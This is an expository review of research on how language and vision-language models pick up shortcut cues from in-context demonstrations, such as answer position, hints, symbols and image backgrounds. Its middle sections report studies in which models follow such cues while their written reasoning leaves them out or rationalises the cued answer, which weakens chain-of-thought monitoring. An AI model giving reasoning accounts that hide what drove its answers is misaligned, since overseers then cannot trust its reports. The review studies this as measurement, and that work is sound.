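*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark based on the same idea, named after an error that babies make at around 8 to 12 months. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy under box A will reach for box A again, even after watching someone put the toy under box B.

Each question has two options, A and B. In the ordinary prompts, the right answer varies. In the A-not-B prompts, it is A in every demonstration and B in the final question. Han and colleagues tested four models with 3, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations on arithmetic (MathQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), cause and effect (Winogrande) and science (SciQ). The table gives percent accuracy with 25 demonstrations, first for ordinary prompts and then for A-not-B prompts.

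| Model | MathQA | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28 → 24 | 92 → 90 | 86 → 78 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 6 | 92 → 62 | 50 → 28 | 96 → 90 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 50 → 28 | 94 → 92 | 82 → 82 | 92 → 94 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 86 → 92 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 94 |

The headline drop of "as many as 83.3%" is the relative fall in Llama 3 8B's score on MathQA, from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. The same model also lost 30 points on CommonsenseQA, but the relative fall there is only 32.6% because it started from 92%. The 36% baseline is odd, since guessing between two options would give 50%. Llama 3 70B also scored only 28% to 36% on the ordinary MathQA prompts, so something besides the position pattern was lowering scores, perhaps answers that the scoring could not read as A or B.

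Many of the smaller differences could be chance. Han and colleagues report 100 questions per task, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for an accuracy near 50%. But all 128 accuracies in their main results are even numbers, as they would be with 50 questions, and the standard error would then be about 7 points. Accuracy fell in 29 of the 64 comparisons, rose in 29 and stayed the same in six. The evidence for an effect comes mainly from Llama 3 8B and from Qwen1.5 72B on MathQA. Llama 3 8B lost at least 24 points on MathQA and at least 10 on CommonsenseQA at every number of demonstrations. Qwen1.5 72B gained 2 points on MathQA with three demonstrations but lost 22 with 25.

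The two kinds of prompt also differ in their final questions, because only the A-not-B prompts always have B as the final answer. A model that favours B for any reason will therefore score higher on them, and one that favours A will score lower. A preference for B probably explains why Qwen1.5 7B did better on MathQA with A-not-B prompts, scoring 88% rather than 64% with three demonstrations. When Han and colleagues reversed the letters, using B for the demonstrations and A for the final answer, the model's accuracy fell in three of four comparisons and stayed the same in the other. It fell in all eight comparisons when they used C and D or E and F. They conclude that this model has a bias between the letters A and B. Ordinary demonstrations followed by questions whose answer is always B would have been a better baseline for all four models.

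One of their follow-up experiments comes close to that. It used 80 arithmetic demonstrations with five options, and the correct answer to the final question was always E. In one version, each letter was right in 16 demonstrations. In the other, A to D were right in 20 each and E in none. Both Llama 3 models did significantly worse in the second version. A fixed preference for some letter cannot explain this, because the final answer was E in both versions. The pattern differs, though, because the model has to pick a letter that has never been right rather than resist one that always has been.

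### When following the pattern is a sensible guess

Someone who could not solve the final question would do well to guess A. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how often A is right and considers every frequency equally likely. After n demonstrations that all have the answer A, the odds that the next answer is also A are n + 1 to 1. The reader then combines this with the question itself:

odds of B = odds of B from the question alone × 1 / (n + 1)

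With three demonstrations, the reader should answer B only if the question alone makes B more than 80% likely; with 25, the threshold rises to 96%. Such a reader would lose the most accuracy on questions it finds hard and in prompts with many demonstrations. This broadly fits the results, in which accuracy fell most in arithmetic and hardly at all in science. An A-not-B score therefore reflects a model's confidence in its answers as well as its tendency to follow patterns.

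Explaining its answers helped Llama 3 8B somewhat. On A-not-B arithmetic prompts with 25 demonstrations, it scored 18% with explanations and 6% without. With explanations but no demonstrations, it scored 48%, so most of the loss remained. Han and colleagues also report that people resist the pattern, but their comparison had only two students in each group.

Tests of this kind measure sensitivity to an artificial regularity. Few real prompts contain 25 questions with the answer in the same place, and shuffling the options easily removes the cue. A large, well-controlled drop in accuracy shows that an irrelevant pattern can affect answers more than the content of a question, but resistance to this cue is again weak evidence of resistance to others.

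### Asking each question both ways

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) deal with fixed preferences by asking each question twice, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one version and to the wrong answer in the other. For the position cue, this only requires swapping the two options. A model that always picks the first option gets every question right in one version and wrong in the other, so its accuracy differs by 100 points between versions. For a model that ignores position, the difference is near zero.

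They measure the gap in three settings: without demonstrations, with unbiased demonstrations drawn from ordinary questions, and with biased demonstrations in which the cue always points to the right answer. The gap in the first setting reflects only imported shortcuts, and any increase from the second setting to the third reflects acquired ones. The main A-not-B comparison cannot separate the two.

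Most of the experiments used 12 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The 100 questions asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and each prompt with demonstrations included 25 demonstrations. The text cues were the order of the options, a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), and asterisks around one option. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

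To check whether a gap could be chance, Balasubramanian and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where the model got one version right and the other wrong. Let a be the number it got right only when the cue helped, and b the number it got right only when the cue misled:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, their threshold for significance. Two invented models show how the test works with 100 pairs.

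| Both right | Right only when the cue helps (a) | Right only when it misleads (b) | Both wrong | Accuracy gap | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 12 points | 5.1 |
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 12 points | 3.0 |

Both models score 70% when the cue helps and 58% when it misleads, but only the gap in the top row is significant. The other model's answers changed more often in both directions, so a 12-point difference is more likely to be chance. If researchers had used separate sets of 100 questions for the two versions, the standard test for comparing two percentages would have given p ≈ 0.08 for both models. Pairing the questions can therefore reveal effects that the unpaired test would miss. But the formula is unreliable when very few answers change. If four answers change and all four follow the cue, χ² is 4 and the gap counts as significant, even though four tosses of a fair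 coin all land the same way one time in eight.

Biased demonstrations significantly increased the accuracy gaps for the four models trained by reinforcement learning to reason (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5), but not for the other eight. Large gaps were common even with unbiased demonstrations or none at all, so a researcher who tested only biased demonstrations could easily have blamed the prompt for shortcuts the models already had.

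The other eight models may still have learned something from the pattern, despite the null result. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not put visual cues in the demonstrations for many of the open models, because those models handle multiple images poorly. The reasoning models may simply be better at picking up patterns from 25 demonstrations.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

When an answer changed in the direction of the cue, Balasubramanian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the model's written reasoning into three classes:

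- **relied**: the reasoning gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer
- **discarded**: it mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant
- **unmentioned**: it does not mention the cue at all

If the cue did change the answer, only reasoning in the "relied" class describes what happened. The four models trained by reinforcement learning produced such reasoning far more often than the others, whose rate was effectively zero however large their gaps were. The four models' reasoning mentioned text cues more often than visual ones, and hints more often than asterisks. It almost never mentioned the left-right arrangement or the thickness of a box. Biased demonstrations did not make it mention a cue more often, which surprised Balasubramanian and colleagues, since 25 consistent examples should make a pattern easier to notice.

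They then ran similar tests on text-only models, both reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and ordinary ones such as DeepSeek-V3. The cue in the demonstrations was a cultural reference or similar slant in the content, an asterisk after the right option, or the right answer always coming first. The two groups were about equally susceptible to these cues. The reasoning models mentioned the slant and the asterisk somewhat more often than the ordinary models did, but both groups rarely mentioned that the right answer had always come first.

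More recent models behave in much the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models demonstrations with the right answer always in the same position. This changed 10% to 34% of answers, and six of the models revealed the pattern in their reasoning in only about 5% of those cases. Position seems to matter much less without demonstrations. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) moved a chosen wrong option to position (A) in prompts to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which switched to that option in only 186 of 5,976 runs (3%).

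Some answers change by chance, which lowers these mention rates. In the top row of the invented example, 20 answers changed toward the cued answer and eight changed away from it. If eight of the 20 would have changed anyway, a model that described its reasons perfectly would name the cue in only 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%. This correction matters when a model names a cue half the time, but chance changes cannot explain rates near zero.

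Balasubramanian and colleagues examined two cues that nobody had planted. In Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds, models cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they almost never cited gender as a reason for judging whether a person's hair was blond. This is weaker evidence of unreported cue use than it looks, because gender probably changed few answers. CelebA's accuracy gaps were 10 points or less, compared with up to 64 points for Waterbirds. The CelebA images also have no paired versions to show which answers gender changed.

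### Other cues in the demonstrations

Chua and Evans counted how often models mentioned two cues that came from demonstrations. One was the black square beside the right option. The other was a demonstration with a wrong label, followed by the same question and a warning that some labels might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the one the cue indicated, and the percentage of those switched answers in which the model said the cue had influenced it.

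| Model | Square: switched | Square: named | Wrong label: switched | Wrong label: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.9 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 48.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.8 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 3.1 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 1.1 | 12.3 | 0.7 |

The three reasoning models mentioned the cues much more often than the two ordinary models, but still in fewer than half of the cases. An instruction to include all relevant factors did not significantly help the ordinary models. Training may partly explain the omissions. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, and it usually preferred the one that did not mention the cue. Rewarding models for responses that such a judge prefers could therefore discourage them from mentioning cues.

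Chua and colleagues checked some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses by hand and found none that mentioned such cues. The model gave the answer marked by a square on 64.2% of questions, compared with 12.5% without any cue, and none of the 55 responses checked mentioned the square. In another test, the model had to judge from the odds whether a bet had been worth taking. In the demonstrations, good bets had always won and bad ones had always lost, but in the final question the outcome pointed to the wrong answer. The model answered wrongly 47.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% when outcomes and labels in the demonstrations were unrelated. None of the 15 responses checked mentioned this pattern, although a sample this small is compatible with a true mention rate as high as 18%.

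Chua and colleagues also gave the model an early form of the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues later tested, again with suggested answers as the only cue. This reduced the square's effect from 52 to 21 points, while further training without cues reduced it to 34. The trained model still followed the square on some questions, and none of the 30 responses checked mentioned it. Evidently, training a model to resist a cue doesn't necessarily make it report the cue when it still follows it.

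### Reasoning that sounds right and reasoning that breaks off

A reader may not be able to tell from the reasoning that anything is wrong. Chua and colleagues judged that 27.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to biased prompts on the knowledge test MMLU were coherent arguments for the answer the cue indicated. For example, when asked what was most likely to produce economic growth, the model argued for "a falling stock of capital goods" on the grounds that this can mean businesses are investing in newer technology. Another 24.1% supported the cue's answer but contained self-contradictions or other obvious flaws.

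Balasubramanian and colleagues found similar breaks in their vision-language models. One response described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning even when the reasoning never mentions a cue. The reversals were less common with visual cues, which the models also mentioned least.

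### Why models name some cues and not others

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A hint is a plausible reason for an answer, whereas the position of earlier answers looks arbitrary. They say they have no theory to explain the difference, and Young's results make their suggestion harder to defend. Young's text hints named a wrong answer and gave a source for it. By one judge's count, when a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it was said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time if it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. If "reasonable" meant proper, models should have acknowledged the answer-key hint less often. It could mean informative, but 25 right answers in the same position are informative too. A simpler possible explanation is that models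 mostly mention what the prompt states in words, and the prompt never states the position pattern.

These rates also depend on how acknowledgment is measured. In Young's study, models acknowledged the text hints in 69.7% of cases according to the main judge, but in 82.6% of the same responses according to a second method that began with a keyword search. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. The wording of the hint probably matters too, since DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints but only 39% in an earlier study with less explicit ones. Comparing models within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing rates across studies.

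### How much silence tells a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability u that a cue changed an answer, and then finds that the reasoning does not mention it. Let m be the share of changed answers for which this model names this cue, and assume that it never names the cue otherwise. By Bayes' rule:

P(the cue changed the answer | no mention) = u(1 − m) / (1 − um)

The next table shows what happens if u is 30%.

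| Rate of mention when the cue changes the answer (m) | Example | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | GPT-3.5 Turbo and the square, in the responses checked | 30% |
| 25% | DeepSeek-R1 and the square | 24% |
| 90% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Young's text hints | 4% |

When the model's reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the reader learns nothing in the first case and very little in the second. The omission is informative only if the model is known to mention that cue almost every time it uses it, and a repeated answer position is among the cues that models mention least often. To measure how often a model mentions a cue it uses, researchers have to add or remove the cue and see which answers change, and that experiment already shows whether the model uses it.

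A model's reasoning is better evidence of whether a cue influenced the answer when it mentions the cue than when it doesn't. For the three reasoning models in Chua and Evans's study, the answer had switched in 68% to 88% of cases where the reasoning attributed it to the black square.

Written reasoning can leave out ordinary steps as well as cues. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without acknowledging the error or showing a new calculation.

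Starting from changes in the answers is therefore safer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this with an automated search for cues that nobody planted. Language models suggest factors that might matter, and the system varies the inputs to test each one. It keeps the factors that significantly change the decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning. One such factor affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications.

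## Removing the question, the image or the most similar examples

If researchers delete the question from multiple-choice items and the model still picks the right option more often than chance, it must be relying on something other than the question. Similarly, if accuracy stays the same when the images are removed from the demonstrations, the model did not need those images to reach that accuracy. Researchers can run these tests without guessing beforehand which cue the model uses, but the tests don't identify the cue.

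### Answer options without a question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options without the question. Each demonstration likewise contained only four options and the correct letter. The prompts included 5 demonstrations for MMLU (a knowledge test), 10 for HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and up to 25 for ARC (science questions). Always giving the most frequent correct letter would score about 25%. The models beat this baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%.

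People wrote HellaSwag's correct continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may reveal the answer. When Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on HellaSwag's options alone, it reached 72.1%. The same procedure barely beat the baseline on ARC. The larger models' success on ARC therefore probably depends on knowledge from their training rather than on quirks of the dataset's wording, unless T5 had too few examples to find those quirks.

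Memorisation was one of three explanations that Balepur and colleagues tested. They restored the question but made the options useless by making all four the correct answer, leaving them blank or removing them. A model that remembered the correct letter would still have done well, but none clearly beat the baseline. This rules out only one form of contamination, because a model that remembered the wording of the correct answer but not its letter would fail these tests and still succeed when given only the options.

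Balepur and colleagues then showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted *k* options including the right one, it scored 1/*k*. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together. The researchers infer that the models may compare options, for instance by choosing the one even number among odd ones.

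A simpler explanation is that yes-or-no judgments discard information. Suppose a model assigns the right option a 40% chance of being correct and each of the other three 20%. If it judges each option separately, it rejects all four because each is below 50%, and it scores 0.25. If it sees the options together, it picks the right one, even though it uses only its separate estimates for each. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 even did better with one option at a time.

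The last explanation is that a model works out what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to accuracy with the options-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than a random one from the test set. But the items answered correctly with the two methods overlapped only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), so guessing the question probably explains only part of the options-only accuracy.

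For Llama 2 on ARC, they also read a sample of 100 questions. Of these, 28 tested the same knowledge as the original question, 57 were answerable but different, and 15 had no answer among the options. A person using a search engine correctly answered 100% of the matching questions, 29.3% of the different ones and 0% of the rest. That is about 45% overall, and the matching questions account for nearly two thirds of the correct answers.

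Every prompt in the study contained demonstrations, so it is unclear whether they taught the models any of this. Running the test without demonstrations, or with their letters shuffled, would help to find out. More reasoning seems to make little difference to options-only accuracy. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning longer but its accuracy only slightly higher.

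### What success without the question leaves open

Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly with the question and 50% without it. If it sometimes ignores the question and answers from the options alone, this can explain at most 50 of the 80 percentage points. It may explain none of them, because the model may read every question and know the answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore call their result an initial ceiling on the use of cues in the options.

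Even the ceiling covers only cues that lie entirely within the options. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with sentence pairs from the inference dataset SNLI. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. The table illustrates this with invented words.

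| Word in the hypothesis | Premise has "ruby" | Premise has "opal" | Premise has "jade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "north" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| "south" | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| "west" | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model given only one of the two sentences can do no better than chance. Given both, it can score 100% without understanding either. Word overlap is a naturally occurring cue of the same kind, because an option that shares words with the question doesn't stand out once the question is removed. A model's failure without the question therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

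Testing whether a model uses a cue when it has the whole input requires disambiguating queries. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took inference items that a model could label correctly without the context, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when a strong cue in the rest of the input favored the original label. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, covered more tasks, included in-context learning, and found that some models rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

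The equivalent for multiple choice would keep the four options and replace the question with one that makes a different option correct. Researchers would select items on which the model consistently picks the same option without seeing the question, and count how often it still picks that option when given the new question. They could then calculate a cue-following rate, with the model's options-only answer as the cue. Items on which the model doesn't consistently pick one option would show how often it makes mistakes without such a cue.

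This test would also settle how to judge a model that reconstructs the question. Inferring a missing question from the options is good reasoning, and arguably the best response to an odd request, but a model that is given a question and answers the one it would have expected instead is making a mistake.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) recommends a related test for models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. The test moves one cue within the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the cue.

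### Demonstrations without their images

Demonstrations for a vision-language model usually consist of an image, a question and an answer. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) removed the demonstration images or replaced them with white rectangles. This hardly changed performance on three question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset. Removing the query's image instead cut scores by up to 50% on question answering and by nearly 100% on captioning.

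The text mattered much more than the images. Replacing the answers with random words reduced performance almost to zero, and pairing the answers with unrelated questions also reduced it considerably. But replacing an answer with one to the same question about a different picture made little difference. If the question is how many books a photograph shows, the model can still learn from "5" that it should give a number, even when the photograph shows three books. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with random labels in text. The design of the models contributes to the weak effect of the images. In Flamingo-type models, the layer that combines text with images lets each word draw only on the image just before it, so the demonstration images can affect the answer only indirectly. But Qwen-VL, which doesn't have this restriction, behaved similarly.

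*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) also found that text drives most of the learning. But *MIBench* (2024) reports that removing demonstration images lowered most models' scores on one kind of visual question, and that the drop was larger with more demonstrations. OpenFlamingo was an exception. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that the importance of images and text varies from task to task.

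Ignoring the demonstration images is not necessarily a fault, because a model that can already caption photographs has little to learn from four more captioned ones except the preferred style. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) tested this by changing how answers were scored. Under exact matching, a model that replies "I don't know" gets no credit when the expected answer is "Unanswerable", and it can learn the expected wording from demonstrations. When a language model judged the meaning instead, the benefit of demonstrations almost disappeared. On such datasets, removing the images reveals little about whether a model can learn from images, because it learns little from the demonstrations anyway.

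### Tasks that need the images

VL-ICL Bench therefore has ten tasks that a model should not be able to do without examples. In one, the demonstrations give invented names such as "dax" and "perpo" to two kinds of object, and the model must name the object in a new picture. In another, images show arithmetic problems such as "2 ? 7", and the model must work out from the demonstrated answers which operation the question mark stands for. GPT-4V's accuracy on these problems rose from 24% without demonstrations to 92% with the number of demonstrations that worked best.

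The gains on the naming task look larger than they are. Every model scored 0% without demonstrations because none could guess the invented names. But a model that has seen both names and picks one at random will get about half the answers right. The best scores for Phi-3-Vision (50.0%) and LongVA (52.7%) are therefore no evidence that either model connected the names with the images. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, which scored 98.7%, clearly did. A better baseline would be a prompt that contains the names but not the images.

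Chen, Liu and colleagues include that baseline in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025). Their dataset, TrueMICL, has seven tasks and 650 test questions, and its main design rule is that no task should be solvable without the demonstration images. The table gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy in percent with no demonstrations, with the text of four demonstrations, and with the text and images of four.

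| Task | None | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the arithmetic operation | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 |
| Calculate with the numbers on a clock | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Find which feature marks the odd one out | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 |
| Count objects of a certain kind | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Complete a sudoku | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Complete a palindromic number | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 |
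| Name a new film character | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |

The text added less than 5 points on average and the images added almost 37, so Qwen2-VL did learn from the images. On VQAv2, an ordinary dataset of questions about pictures, the same three prompts gave 78.6%, 78.7% and 79.1%. A researcher using only VQAv2 might have concluded that the model cannot learn from demonstration images. The images in TrueMICL helped Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision less, adding 13 and 17 points respectively.

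Chen, Liu and colleagues say that every category of task requires both text and images. The sudoku task evidently does not, since Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the puzzles with no demonstrations and GPT-4o solved 94%. A harder version works better, because GPT-4o went from 0% to 91% with four demonstrations. On the clock task, Qwen2-VL gained only 3 points from the images, but this does not show that it ignored them, because it may have been unable to read the clocks or do the sums.

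A large gain shows that a model used the images, but not which features of them it used. When asked to name a film character, the model could copy the name from the example with the most similar picture, perhaps because the costume or background matched. A second set of pictures, showing the same characters in different clothes and places, would test for that.

### Images that contradict what the model expects

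Demonstrations can also weaken an imported shortcut. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models altered images, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers "2", as it would for a normal peacock. The researchers paired altered images with ordinary ones across five tasks and, where possible, made each answer equally common in the demonstrations.

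With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) rose by 27.2 points on the altered images and by 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 15.1 points on the altered images and fell by 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could already detect the unusual features, but that their expectations overrode what they detected.

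Part of the gain may come from the model learning to avoid the usual answer, since the demonstrations mixed ordinary and altered images and so showed that this answer is often wrong. Avoiding it would help on altered images and hurt on ordinary ones. In counting, the largest model gained 29.4 points on the altered images and lost 6.3 on the ordinary ones, which partly fits this explanation. That model had no such loss on the other four tasks, so avoidance can't be the main cause. Removing the images from the demonstrations would be a useful check, because a model could still learn to avoid the usual answer from text that describes a dog with five legs.

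### The nearest demonstrations

Given a long prompt with thousands of demonstrations, a model may learn a rule from all of them or copy from the few that resemble the query. Baldassini and colleagues found signs of copying with images. When they selected demonstrations similar to the query, the models did no better than a majority vote over the demonstrations' answers. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models were voting. Their answers would also have to match the vote on each item, including the items the vote gets wrong.

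Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested this by removal. For each query, they took out either the 10% of demonstrations that shared the most words with it or the 10% that shared the fewest, and calculated:

ratio = score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%

If a model scores 80% without the least similar demonstrations and 64% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25. The reported ratio is an average over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. It was well above 1 for most classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics, summarization and most other reasoning tasks. On two datasets of customer requests, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with only the nearest 10% of demonstrations as with all of them, especially in long prompts.

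One of these datasets has 150 labels, so removing the nearest demonstrations might remove every example with the correct label. Zou and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing the nearest demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. They found the same pattern, so the models were using the similarity itself.

Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, separates "similar-sample learning" tasks, where the ratio is high, from "all-sample learning" tasks, where it is near 1. The second name promises too much. A model that learns equally from every demonstration has a ratio of 1, but so does a model that ignores them all. The scores suggest that the demonstrations often contributed little:

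| Model and type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B, similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B, all-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |

Sixteen times as much text raised the all-sample scores by only about 3 points. Zou and colleagues also compared new demonstrations with repeated copies of old ones, and on some of these tasks the new ones did not help significantly more. At 128,000 tokens, Llama's performance collapsed and it often got stuck repeating its reasoning, which reflects trouble with long prompts rather than a choice of rule.

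*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning tasks by selecting demonstrations instead of removing them. It argues that matching similar questions does not explain the gains from many worked solutions, because two questions can look alike but need different methods. A similar example may then mislead the model.

Relying on the nearest examples is often sensible, since two customers who describe a lost card in nearly the same words probably want the same thing. This reliance becomes a shortcut when a small difference in wording changes the answer. Removing the nearest examples cannot show what a model does in that case. Researchers would have to leave the nearest demonstration in the prompt and make its correct label differ from the query's. *DecodingTrust* did this with edited copies of the query, but its tasks had two labels, so a model could succeed by reversing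 the copy's label. The customer requests would make a better test because they have 150 labels, and ruling out one would not reveal the answer.

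## Models with known training and evidence from inside the network

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically even if one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle heuristic. Disambiguating queries reveal the difference only if researchers have thought of the cue that the heuristic uses. Researchers can learn more by training a small model themselves, so that they know all of its training data, or by examining a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

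### A task with two perfect solutions

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained small transformers on sequences in which a trigger token appears twice. The model has to output the token that followed the trigger the first time. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each place, the trigger is at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5.

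A model can solve this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the next token, a mechanism called an induction head. Alternatively, it can copy the token in the middle of the sequence, at position (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. Both rules are 100% accurate on the training sequences. If the first trigger moves to position 2, the answer is at position 3, but the positional rule still copies position 5.

Kawata and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, the variety of the training sequences determines which rule wins. The positional rule needs a separate association for every gap length, while the copying rule is the same for all of them. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with gap length ℓ, the measure of variety is:

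R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all values of q(ℓ)/ℓ

R is 1 when there is a single gap length and 0.27 when lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. The model learns to copy correctly when R is low enough, and the threshold falls as the number of different triggers grows. A three-layer model with ordinary training made a similar but less sharp transition.

The one-layer model's weights contained both rules, and only the rules' relative strength changed, so it may be a mistake to ask which rule a model "has".

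### Learners trained on images with a misleading background

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained transformers with 80 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of GPT-3, to classify images from labelled examples. Each sequence had 512 examples from Waterbirds, with 90% of the water birds and 90% of the land birds on the matching background. A pretrained vision model converted each image into a list of 768 numbers beforehand.

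The usual method trains the model to predict each label from the examples before it. A model trained this way did not use the examples, and was about as accurate with four of them as with 512. Every training sequence had used the same relation between images and labels, so the model could store that relation in its weights. Its reliance on the background was therefore a shortcut imported from training.

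Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the 768 numbers for each sequence, so that no stored rule would work and the model had to learn from the examples. They also inserted queries after the examples, chose these queries so that background did not predict the label, and trained the model only on its answers to them.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst-performing combination of label and cue, with 512 examples. Waterbirds-severe adds a strong background signal because the original image representations captured backgrounds poorly. In CelebA, gender is the cue for blond hair. GroupDRO, a conventional method, trains a classifier to do well on its worst group.

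| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Shuffled numbers | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 |
| Balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 |
| Both changes | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 |

Shuffling alone lowered accuracy on Waterbirds-severe to 10.9% with four examples, compared with 83.0% for the model that ignored its examples. A model that has to learn from its examples can also learn their shortcuts. About two thirds of four-example prompts contain no bird on the "wrong" background, so they fit both the bird rule and the background rule. Adding balanced queries raised four-example accuracy to 61.9%, which is too high to come only from the prompts that distinguish the rules, so the training must have changed which rule the model follows by default.

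The new default was narrow, as the model had apparently learned to discard one particular background signal. Harutyunyan and colleagues took the model trained with both changes on Waterbirds and tested it on Waterbirds-severe, where it got every bird on the usual background right and every other bird wrong. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, to predict the background. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe's accuracy fell from layer to layer.

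Training on millions of sequences from varied artificial tasks produced a more general learner. With 256 examples, the best version scored 92.2% on Waterbirds, which was not in its training data. On Waterbirds-severe, where the cue is much stronger than the many moderate ones it had learned to resist, it scored 2.3%, while GroupDRO scored 78.6%.

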